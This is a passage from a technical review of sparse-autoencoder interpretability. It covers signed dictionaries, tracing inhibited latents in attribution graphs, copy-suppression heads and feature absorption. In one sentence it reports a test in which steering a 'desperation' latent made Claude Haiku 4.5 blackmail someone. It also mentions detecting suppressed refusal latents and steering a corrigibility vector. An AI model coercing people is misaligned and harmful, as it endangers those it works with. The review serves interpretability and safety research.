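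The values in this dictionary are still zero or positive, so it needs a separate direction for each kind of decrease. For example, a direction that makes a model apologise less would have a positive value whenever the positive texts contain fewer apologies. Hiramatsu and colleagues label each direction by steering the model with it and having a language model compare the steered outputs with normal ones. This comparison can reveal decreases as well as increases. A decrease would be harder to recognise by reading the texts on which a latent is most active, which is the usual way of labelling latents.

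## Do dictionaries with signed activations do better?

Signed dictionaries can reconstruct activations about as well as positive-only dictionaries with twice as many latents. However, in a blinded test, the positive and negative values of a signed latent almost never represented opposites that anyone could name. A negative value on a latent labelled "refusal" could therefore mean something unrelated to refusal.

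### Keeping the largest values of either sign

Zhu and colleagues built a signed dictionary, AbsTopK, by dropping the non-negativity constraint from TopK. For each activation, it keeps the $k$ latents whose totals have the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.

The main illustration is a latent whose sign distinguishes "man" from "woman". It shows that one signed latent can represent both ends of a concept, but a single example doesn't show how common such latents are.

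For a broader test, they trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on two layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity. Some advantage is expected, because a signed latent can use both $d$ and $-d$, which gives a signed dictionary twice as many directions.

They also compared the dictionaries on seven probing and steering tasks. The table shows six of them, with scores averaged over the eight combinations of model and layer (higher is better).

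| Task | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Disrupt the probe for one class but not the others | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Remove hazardous biology knowledge only | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Keep general latents working in specific cases | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Change one fact about something but not its other facts | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
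| Classify texts from a few latents | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

AbsTopK had the best score outright in 40 of the 48 comparisons. Its lead was clear on the misleading-cue and probe-disruption tasks, where it won every time, and small on the others. But *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) left out those two tasks because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability. The 48 comparisons also have no error bars, so score differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

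The misleading-cue task may favour signed dictionaries for another reason. In one version, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, then ablate latents to stop it from relying on gender. If one signed latent represents both male and female, ablating it removes both, while with a positive-only dictionary researchers may have to ablate two latents.

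The seventh task compared the dictionaries with the difference of means, which needs labelled examples. The researchers steered Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B towards safer answers to harmful requests. The safety score, averaged over both models and two layers in each, rose from 18 without steering to 75.6 with AbsTopK, 75.9 with the difference of means and about 74 with the positive-only dictionaries. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell from 64.8 to 63.7 with AbsTopK, 63.5 with the difference of means and about 62 with the positive-only dictionaries.

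AbsTopK therefore roughly tied with the difference of means, although using it still requires someone to choose which latent to steer. Its small lead over the positive-only dictionaries probably comes from a better set of directions. The ability to subtract can't explain the lead, because researchers can set a latent in any of these dictionaries to a negative value when steering.

### A threshold on each side of zero

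AbsTopK keeps the same number of latents on every input, however many concepts are present. Wieciech and colleagues' sign-aware gated autoencoder instead determines separately for each latent whether it is active. It extends the gated autoencoder, a positive-only design in which one calculation determines whether a latent is active and another determines how strongly.

Each latent has a single direction $d$, which serves both signs. The dictionary first computes the projection $t = d^\top (x - b_d)$, where $x$ is the activation and $b_d$ is the dictionary's constant offset. It then computes a gate score $\pi = \alpha t + \beta$ with learned numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the simplest version, which Wieciech and colleagues recommend, the latent's value is

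$$a = \begin{cases} g\,t & \text{if } \pi > \theta \text{ or } \pi < -\theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is a learned scale and $\theta$ is a learned threshold, and the formula omits an offset in the value. The range from $-\theta$ to $\theta$ is the dead zone, where the latent stays at zero. If $\theta$ and $g$ are both 1 and the gate score equals the projection, projections of 3, 0.4 and −3 give values of 3, 0 and −3. The threshold determines only whether the latent is active, so the value of 3 is not reduced, whereas a ReLU shifted by 1 would reduce it to 2.

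A signed dictionary saves latents when features come in exactly opposite pairs. Suppose a positive-only dictionary needs $H$ latents, one for each feature, and a fraction $p$ of the features belong to such pairs. A signed dictionary needs one latent per pair and one for each remaining feature, which comes to

$$H_{\pm} = H\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)$$

For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 features form 1,000 opposed pairs, $p$ is 0.2 and the signed dictionary needs 9,000 latents. Halving the dictionary without losing anything would require every feature to have an opposite.

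The formula worked in synthetic data with 128 two-ended axes, where $p$ is 1. A signed dictionary with 128 latents had the same reconstruction error (0.00996) as a positive-only one with 256, while a positive-only dictionary with 128 had an error of 0.01298. A harder synthetic test put 16 opposed pairs in two dimensions. When two or more pairs were active at once, the dictionary represented fewer than 5% of them with a single latent of the right sign.

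### Half as many latents in real models

Wieciech and colleagues then tested two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In a middle layer of each, they trained dictionaries on the MLP's output, the attention heads' output and the activation after the whole layer, with three random seeds for each. They compared signed dictionaries of 16,384 latents with positive-only gated dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. All the dictionaries had about 64 latents active per token.

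The table shows the signed dictionary's result minus the positive-only dictionary's result, in percentage points. Variance explained measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, and dead latents are latents that never activate.

| Model and site | Variance explained, against double width | Dead latents, against double width | Dead latents, against equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +1.6 | −73.5 | −47.6 |
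| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.8 | −34.9 | −26.2 |
| Pythia-1B, whole layer | +0.1 | −54.3 | −1.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +2.2 | −82.0 | −51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.7 | −62.2 | −56.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B, whole layer | −0.1 | −41.3 | +10.2 |

The signed dictionary reconstructed the activations about equally well at every site with half as many latents, but this doesn't mean that most features come in opposed pairs. On Pythia-1B's MLP output, about 74% of the larger positive-only dictionary's latents were dead, leaving roughly 8,600 live. Nearly all of the signed dictionary's 16,384 latents were live, so it had almost twice as many live latents as the positive-only one.

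Allowing negative values isn't enough by itself to improve reconstruction. On the same MLP output, AbsTopK with 32,768 latents explained 66.6% of the variance. The positive-only gated dictionary of that size explained 71.1%, and the sign-aware one explained 74.1%.

The sign-aware design is also harder to train. Without an extra loss term to train the gate, it used only about two latents per token, and 98% of its latents were dead. At full width, on SmolLM3-3B's whole-layer activations, reconstruction collapsed in 17 of 24 runs. In the worst run, the squared error was more than five times that of always guessing the average activation. The collapse typically began within ten steps of when the thresholds started training.

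Resetting the thresholds of dead latents during training seems to prevent the collapse. None of the 48 complete half-width runs with resets failed. At full width, none of the 16 runs with resets collapsed, but four deteriorated, and the records cover only about half of the planned training.

### Do the two ends mean opposite things?

Depending on the site, 8% to 77% of half-width latents were active often enough on both sides for Wieciech and colleagues to measure them. To test whether the two sides were related in meaning, they ran a blinded audit of 150 of these latents, 25 from each combination of model and site.

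For each latent, they prepared two unlabelled sets of 12 passages, one from each side, with the activating token highlighted and the values removed. Two language models independently described each set. They then classified the two sides as opposites, on the same subject but not opposites, unrelated, or unclear.

The judges found a coherent opposition in 2 (1.5%) of the 135 cases on which they agreed. They found none in a control group of randomly paired sides from different latents, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. They called the two sides unrelated for 64% of the sign-aware latents, compared with 65% of the random pairings. The figure was 59% for AbsTopK latents and 63% for pairs of positive-only latents with nearly opposite directions, so the lack of a relationship between opposite sides isn't specific to signed dictionaries.

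The judges agreed only moderately with each other, and when both sets came from the same side of a latent, they recognised a relation just 75% of the time. The 64% is therefore probably too high, but the same bias should affect the random pairings. Both sides made at least partial sense to both judges in only 36% of the latents, which also limits the result because judges can't identify an opposition between things they can't describe. Even among those latents alone, two oppositions would be only about 4%.

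One of the rare successes was a latent in Pythia-1B with concrete, countable nouns at one end and abstract plurals at the other. The "man" and "woman" latent may be a similar exception. Hand-picked examples can make a weak contrast look meaningful. Wieciech and colleagues were motivated by a latent whose positive side responded to passages about groups campaigning for education reform and whose negative side responded to passages about media owned by Rupert Murdoch. After the audit, they warned readers not to infer from such examples that signed latents generally encode opposites.

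### Steering one latent in both directions

The two ends of a signed latent do have opposite effects on the model's output. Wieciech and colleagues set each latent to a range of values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and recorded how the log-probability of every possible next token changed. If $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ are the lists of changes at the two extremes, their score is

$$S = -\text{corr}(\Delta_+, \Delta_-)$$

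A score of 1 means the two extremes change the predictions in exactly opposite ways, and −1 means they change the predictions in the same way. The sign-aware latents averaged 0.83, with site averages ranging from 0.52 to 0.97. AbsTopK latents scored between 0.83 and 0.99, so the benefit seems to come from allowing both signs rather than from the gate.

Pushing the activations both ways along a random direction gave scores from −0.35 to −0.49, because both pushes damaged the predictions in similar ways. Driving two nearly opposite positive-only latents in opposition gave scores from −0.38 to −0.71. A single signed latent therefore worked as a two-way control, unlike the positive-only pairs.

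The comparison between signed latents and pairs depends on how close to opposite the two directions in each pair were. If they were exact opposites, moving along each in turn would be the same as moving both ways along one line, and the pair should score like a signed latent. The researchers chose the best available matches as pairs, so the directions may not have been exact opposites.

Other evidence suggests that closely matched pairs can work. Sun and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B along the directions of frequently active latents that form almost exactly opposite pairs. When steering changed which latent's topic the model's text resembled, the change went in the intended direction 82% and 77% of the time for two of the more successful pairs. The intervention study therefore shows that signed latents do better than roughly opposite pairs, but not necessarily better than closely matched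 ones.

A latent can work as a two-way control without representing two opposite concepts. Pushing it one way makes some words more likely and others less likely, and pushing it the other way reverses those changes, whether or not the two sets of words are related in meaning.

### Why unrelated features share a line

A network can save space by storing two unrelated features in opposite directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

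Storing two features in opposite directions works well because of the ReLU. Suppose feature A lies along $d$ and feature B along $-d$. When only B is active, with a value of 3, the activation is $-3d$. The network computes −3 for A, which the ReLU turns into zero, and 3 for B, so both values are correct. The method fails when A and B are active together, because they cancel. If each is independently active on 20% of inputs, this happens on only 4% of inputs.

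If a language model stored "rabbits" and "tax law" in this way, a signed latent labelled "rabbits" would be −3 on a text about tax law and 0 on a text about cooking, even though neither text mentions rabbits. The negative value would mean "tax law", and the latent would usually be 0 when rabbits are absent.

Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how far their findings apply to real networks. In the toy network of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, one latent matched two features that point in opposite directions along the same line. A better dictionary would match that line even more closely, so improving the reconstruction wouldn't separate the two meanings.

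A dictionary can also combine features that the network stores separately. Wieciech and colleagues calculated the cost for two equally common features that are never active together. If $c$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, and is zero or negative, then storing both in one signed latent loses at least this share of their squared length:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

Representing two features with one signed latent causes no loss if they are exact opposites and a 50% loss if they are at right angles. At $c = -0.8$ the loss is 10%, so training may still pair features this way when latents are scarce. We can't tell from the audit how many of the unrelated pairs come from the network and how many from the dictionary.

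### Quantities that do have two ends

For some directions, positive and negative values are both useful. Sun and colleagues found frequently active latents in Gemma 2 2B that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. They identified these latents using the projection onto each latent's direction instead of the latent's own value, because they suspected that the direction carries the position even where the latent is zero. A signed dictionary could show more of this positional information directly.

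Even among these frequent latents, the two ends are often not opposites in the ordinary sense. In one pair from an early layer, one latent responded to words that carry much of the meaning, and the other to proper nouns and words such as "the" and "in". Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequent latents.

Dorrell, citing Sun and colleagues, reports that the opposed pairs disappear in dictionaries that select latents by absolute value. This shortens the list of latents, but someone still has to work out what each latent's positive and negative activations mean.

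### Detecting an inhibited safety feature

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Wieciech and colleagues tested whether a signed dictionary can detect an inhibited safety-related feature. Zhu and colleagues used harmful requests to test steering, which changes the model's behaviour but doesn't reveal what was happening inside it beforehand. Wieciech and colleagues trained and tested their dictionaries on ordinary web text, and left models trained as assistants for later work.

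A signed dictionary wouldn't necessarily reveal inhibition. If inhibition lowers a refusal latent from 4 to 1, or even to 0, the latent has the same value as it would in a positive-only dictionary. The value would be negative only if the activation moved past the dictionary's zero point. Even then, a reader would have to check the texts that produce negative values before treating the value as evidence of inhibited refusal.

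Signed dictionaries look more promising for differences between two activations, where a decrease is a negative number. Mayne and colleagues examined a corrigibility steering vector with a positive-only dictionary, which gave a value of zero for the concept that the vector removes. A signed latent could have given that concept a negative value. But a signed dictionary also has offsets learned from ordinary activations, so it might still produce the false readings that appeared even for an all-zero vector. Neither study of signed dictionaries tested them on activation differences.

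## How can a feature that was switched off be found?

The most dependable way to find a suppressed feature is to compare the input with a similar one on which the feature is active. Researchers can also pick a latent they suspect was inhibited and trace what lowered its activation. Both approaches require someone to guess what is missing. There seems to be no published method that finds inhibited latents in a language model automatically, although Anthropic has suggested a search that might.

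### What an attribution graph shows

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the tracing of the Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin questions. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model arrived at one particular next word. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents of a transcoder, the likely next words, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Each edge shows how much one node raised or lowered another. For an edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$, the amount is

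$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the value of the first latent and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. The value is never negative, so a negative edge always comes from a negative weight and means inhibition. Apart from constant offsets, the edges into a latent add up to its total before the activation function. To make this sum exact, the method fixes every attention head's pattern at what it was on that prompt. The graph therefore shows what the heads carried from one word to another, but not why they attended where they did.

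Some inhibition is easy to see in these graphs. When a small 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", its basketball latents had positive edges to the word "basketball" and negative edges to "football". "Football" could appear as a node because every word has a score, however low, but the graph omits latents with a value of zero. This keeps it readable, since only about 235 of the 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku are active on an average token.

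### How researchers found the inhibited apology

On the Batkin question, the graph for the first word of the apology contained the "can't answer" latents, which had positive edges from the "unknown name" latents and from latents that respond to user dialogue in general. On the Jordan question, a graph for "Basketball" gave little information about why the model did not apologise, because the "can't answer" latents were inactive or only weakly active. Anthropic's researchers knew about these latents from the Batkin graph, so they traced them on the Jordan question too and found the negative edges that showed what was inhibiting them.

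The interventions on the Batkin and Jordan questions supported this account. The researchers got a similar result when they asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team. The model said it could not confidently name one, and none of the "known answer" latents were active. As the researchers activated those latents more strongly, the "can't answer" latents weakened and the model invented a paper.

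The false answer about Andrej Karpathy seems to be a natural case of the same effect, since some of these latents activated without any intervention. The latents that produced the false title show only a reasonable guess based on Karpathy's field. The model's error was failing to apologise, which was found by comparing this answer with questions on which it did apologise.

### Latents for unknown names in Gemma and Llama

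Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar latents by comparing large sets of names. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the names in between. They then ran a sparse autoencoder on the last token of each name and scored every latent:

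$$\text{score} = \text{share of unknown names that activate it} - \text{share of known names that activate it}$$

Latents were ranked by their lowest score across the four kinds of name. In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent was active on the invented names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" (given as a Beatles song), but not on the real versions. Reversing the subtraction gave a latent for known names.

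Steering the chat version of the model with the unknown-name latent made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. The steering was very strong, about twice the usual length of an activation, so this result alone is weak evidence that the model normally uses the latent. A second experiment is more convincing because it added nothing to the activations. Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far less often. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

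In one of their examples, steering made Gemma decline a question about a famous basketball player. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating the "unknown name" latents on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. The models, latents and steering strengths all differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

A comparison like this finds latents that become inactive as well as latents that become active. The known-name latent, for example, is usually zero on unknown names. But the scores don't show whether something inhibited the latent or nothing activated it. Finding out requires tracing its inputs.

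### Where inhibition drops out of view

Ameisen and colleagues list this problem among the main limitations of their method, which assumes that "only active features are involved" in producing a response. They give the "can't answer" latents as a case where the assumption fails. The most obvious difficulty is that the graph leaves out inactive latents, but inhibition can also be lost when researchers simplify a graph or rank connections across many prompts.

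Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the method simplifies it. It scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. Before scoring, it replaces every edge with its absolute value, so an edge of −3 counts as much as one of +3. This keeps many inhibitory edges in the graph, but the score no longer shows whether a latent supported or opposed the answer. Ameisen and colleagues also mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero, so inhibition would not count toward the score.

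Neither version credits a latent for switching off something that isn't in the graph. On the Jordan question, the "known answer" latents matter largely because they prevent the apology by switching off the "can't answer" latents. If the "can't answer" latents have no node, that effect adds nothing to the score, and the simplified graph could leave out the "known answer" latents too.

**Ranking connections.** Part of the weight between two latents is the same for every prompt, so it might seem possible to look up everything that a latent inhibits. But with millions of latents, nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together, and many of the largest weights make no sense. Ameisen and colleagues filter them by multiplying each weight by a measure of how much the two latents are active together:

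$$\text{score}_{s \to t} = w_{s \to t} \cdot \frac{\text{mean}(a_s a_t)}{\text{mean}(a_t)}$$

Suppose latent $s$ is 1 on half the tokens and 0 on the rest, and the other inputs to latent $t$ always add up to 2. The table shows what happens as the connection from $s$ to $t$ becomes more inhibitory.

| Weight from $s$ to $t$ | Value of $t$ when $s$ is active | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −0.33 |
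| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 |

The score falls to zero once the inhibition is strong enough to work every time. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking doesn't handle inhibition well. In a sample of connections checked on about 150 million tokens, they found that large negative weights were more common among all pairs than among pairs that were ever active together, as the example would predict. The raw weights don't solve the problem, because a large negative weight between two latents that never fire together could mean either that the first always switches the second off or that the two respond to unrelated texts.

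Anthropic still uses this ranking, and it is useful for other purposes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a test with ten groups of similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer when researchers steered with it. A language model was somewhat better at picking that latent when it could see the top-ranked connections. The same update describes several latents related to desperation, one of which could make Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone in a test scenario where it otherwise refused. That latent differed from the others in its connections to later latents. But if it worked partly by switching refusal latents off completely, the ranking would score those connections zero.

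### Comparing prompts and tracing a suspect

Comparing contrastive pairs of prompts is the method that has worked so far, and Ameisen and colleagues expect it to be important in many future analyses. The researcher finds a second prompt on which the missing latent is active, as with the Batkin and Jordan prompts, and looks for latents that are active on only one of the two. This requires knowing roughly what to compare, and when a model gives a bad answer for an unknown reason, there may be no obvious second prompt. The two prompts will also differ in other ways, so some of the latents found will have nothing to do with the answer.

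A researcher who already suspects that a particular latent is relevant can add it to the graph by hand. Even when the latent's value is zero, its inputs have a total before the activation function is applied, and the edges into it show what contributed to that total. A total of −2 might consist of +3 from user dialogue and −5 from a known answer, in which case the known answer inhibited the latent. It might instead consist of a few small negative contributions, in which case there was little to inhibit. However, Ameisen and colleagues point out that choosing latents in advance gives up much of the method's main advantage, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of.

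In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace the total as their standard procedure for image generators. They choose one latent, at one layer and one step of generating the image, and break its total down into contributions from earlier latents. They note that the result remains informative when the latent is inactive. But someone has to choose the latent. Mazur and colleagues looked through roughly 2,000 latents to build about 150 graphs, and each graph takes up to 40 minutes on a high-end chip. The graph includes only active latents as sources, so it omits any inhibited latent that would normally have activated the target.

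### One ablation away from firing

Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive latents that are "one ablation away" from being active, so that researchers don't have to choose candidates in advance. The researcher would ablate each active latent in turn, rerun the model and record which inactive latents become active. On the Jordan question, ablating a "known answer" latent might activate the "can't answer" latents. They present this as a possibility and report no results.

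The search would take a lot of computation. With 235 active latents per token, a 20-token prompt needs about 4,700 ablations, and after each one the researcher has to check millions of latents for changes. The search would probably also return far too many candidates. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many, though it studies models trained on single-cell biological data. Ablating 120 latents in one of them had 52,116 clear effects on later latents. In about a fifth of these, the later latent became more active, which the paper interprets as release from suppression. That is over 10,000 increases, and an increase doesn't show that the latent started at zero or that it matters for the output.

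The search can also miss the latent it is meant to find. Suppose a "can't answer" latent receives +3 from user dialogue and −4 from each of two inhibitors, A and B.

| Ablated | Total before the activation function | Value of the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | 0 |
| A | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 |

Either inhibitor is enough to keep the latent off, so no single ablation switches it on. Ablating every pair would find it, but the 20-token prompt has about 11 million pairs, and a third inhibitor could still keep the latent off.

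*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the general problem with an example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Mueller also points out that nobody had yet shown this kind of exact redundancy in a large language model. Several causes of the same effect usually add up, so removing one makes a measurable difference.

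For inhibited latents, that reassurance holds only if researchers measure the total before the activation function is applied. In the table, the effects of the two inhibitors add up, and ablating either one raises the total from −5 to −1, but the activation function hides this change. A search that recorded totals would detect it, but would also have to handle small changes in the totals of millions of latents.

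Recording totals doesn't help if B becomes active only when A is gone. The total is −1 both before and after ablating A, because B takes over. Researchers have found backup components of this kind in language models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, may have encountered them when they tried to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt". They had to intervene on 3–10% of all attention heads, but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed. They suspect that other heads were compensating.

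A better option for redundant causes is to run the test in the opposite direction. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses components that feed into an OR gate, where any one is enough to produce the effect. Removing components one at a time cannot recover the whole gate, but starting from an input without the effect and adding them one at a time can. In the example, a researcher would start from the Batkin question, where the "can't answer" latent is on, and insert the value that A had on the Jordan question. If the latent switches off, A is an inhibitor, and the same test works for B. Chen and colleagues combine both directions because adding components one at a time fails when an effect needs several together. Their method was not designed for inactive latents, and applying it to them would again require a contrasting prompt on which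 the latent is active.

### Suppression through attention

Attention heads can suppress a word directly. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied a head in GPT-2 Small called L10H7. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

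This attention head is the best-tested example of suppression in a language model. Judging by its weights, for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it would suppress most. The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed on ordinary web text. The change was 23% as large as when they removed the head's whole direct effect, so copy suppression accounts for about 77% of that effect. This result doesn't explain when the head suppresses a token strongly or weakly.

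McDougall and colleagues warn that methods which look only for components that favour the model's answer will overlook heads like L10H7. These heads also distort ablation results. In one test sentence, John and Mary go shopping and Mary then gives some milk to someone, so the next word should be "John". Three heads copy "John" to the output, while L10H7 and a similar head suppress it. When the three copying heads are ablated, the other two suppress "John" less, so it loses less support than expected. This effect explained 39% of the model's recovery from the ablation. A search that ablates one component at a time will therefore underestimate components whose removal also weakens a suppressor.

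A head can also keep a latent inactive by attending less to the word that would activate it, as some heads do with "Spain" in the negated question about its capital. Ferrando and colleagues found that the heads which retrieve facts about a name attend to it less when the name is unknown. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced these heads' attention even to known names. If heads attended less to "Jordan" in this way, tracing the total input to a later basketball latent would show only that the latent received little. The one-ablation search could also miss the cause if it kept attention patterns fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their ablations, because no ablation could then restore the lost attention.

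Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to explain attention. A head's attention score for a pair of words depends on both words, so the method splits the score into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each word. Some contributions are negative. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, the pairing of "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention of heads that respond to matches and lowers the attention of heads that respond to mismatches. "Red" has the opposite effects. Altering these heads' input in the "yellow" prompt to resemble their input in the "red" prompt changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

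The extension makes inhibition in attention visible, but Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that finding the important cases still takes manual inspection. Words also compete for a head's attention, so "Jordan" may receive little attention because another word scored higher, even if nothing lowered the score of "Jordan".

Automation has so far made more progress with active latents. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a pipeline in which language models group and label the latents in a finished graph, which normally takes people a lot of time. The pipeline doesn't use the edges between latents, so it can't distinguish an inhibitor from a latent that supports the answer. It could label an inhibited latent only if someone had already added it to the graph.

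## When a feature reads zero, is the concept absent?

A latent can read zero even though the network represents its concept, for at least five reasons. The dictionary may have no latent for the concept, another latent may represent it instead, or the latent's value may fall below a cutoff. The concept may also lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct, or the latent's label may be wrong. A zero is weak evidence of absence unless someone has measured how often the latent reads zero when the concept is present.

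### Concepts without their own latent

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes can read the board state from its activations, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) cites a 2024 report in which dictionaries found only 9 of 180 board-state features, so there was no latent to check for the other 171.

A larger dictionary doesn't reliably fill such gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger dictionaries may learn narrower versions of concepts that smaller ones already had. For example, a latent for punctuation may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

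Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no latent was active on all twelve. Any single latent that promotes "during" therefore reads zero on at least one of them, even though the model is about to write that word.

### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive on certain inputs because a more specific latent also represents the general concept on those inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a spelling task to identify it, since the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then an unfinished line about a new word, and recorded the activation at that word.

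In one Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. It is active on "snake", "steam" and "soccer" but not on "short", although a linear probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510, but its value is about five times as high, so it adds roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction to the rebuilt activation as latent 6510 does when active.

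Ablating latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. Ablating only the part of the latent that does not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

Absorption happens because training rewards a dictionary for using few latents. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* gives the example "Sam is short". Separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" would be active three times, twice for the letter and once for the word. If the "starts with S" latent is not active on "short", the total falls to two.

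Chanin and colleagues proved that this saving need not make the reconstruction any worse. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The two latents have the values

$$z_1 = \max(0, (s - \delta t)^\top x), \qquad z_2 = \max(0, t^\top x)$$

where $x$ is the activation and $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. In the decoder, the first latent's direction is $s$ and the second's is $t + \delta s$. The table leaves out everything else about the words.

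| Word | Activation | Values without absorption ($\delta = 0$) | Values with full absorption ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | $s$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | $s + t$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The dictionary rebuilds both words perfectly in either case. On "short", the two values add up to $2 - \delta$, so a penalty on their sum pushes $\delta$ towards 1.

With full absorption, the first latent encodes the absence of "short", but this inhibition exists only in the dictionary. Joseph Bloom, a co-author of *A is for Absorption*, said in the paper's online discussion that the work is about how dictionaries obscure what models do, not how models work.

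A specific latent can also be the one that reads zero. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when one "fruit" latent is cheaper than separate latents for "apple" and "pear". Suppose each active latent costs $\lambda$, a text mentions $k$ kinds of fruit, and each kind differs from fruit in general by an amount $\alpha$. The separate latents cost $k\lambda$. The shared one costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper if

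$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With two fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the switch comes at $\lambda = 0.5$. The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, but the data were synthetic.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues count a case of absorption if the probe identifies the letter, all the main latents for that letter read zero, and one other latent that partly aligns with the probe has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words on which the probe is right. It rises as dictionaries get larger and as they use fewer latents per token.

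*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a replication on Gemma 2 2B by the blogger kubadvorak, found an average rate of 3.2%. The rate ranged from 12.7% in a dictionary with 22 active latents per token to 1.0% in one with 445.

Reported absorption rates are much higher for other dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports 49% for a BatchTopK dictionary, a common type, with 40 active latents per token. The test used, from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), also counts partial absorption, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

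There is less evidence about concepts other than spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries on a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words that was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent.

However, kubadvorak found no absorption of "this word is capitalised" among 727 candidate words in Gemma 2 2B or 273 in the 9-billion-parameter version when the test required an effect on the model's answers. A test based only on directions flagged 12%, but it also flagged 3% for a random direction. Absorption therefore probably affects some concepts much more than others, and nobody can reliably predict which. *Looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes a method for finding cases and reports that it doesn't work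 in practice.

### Newer designs

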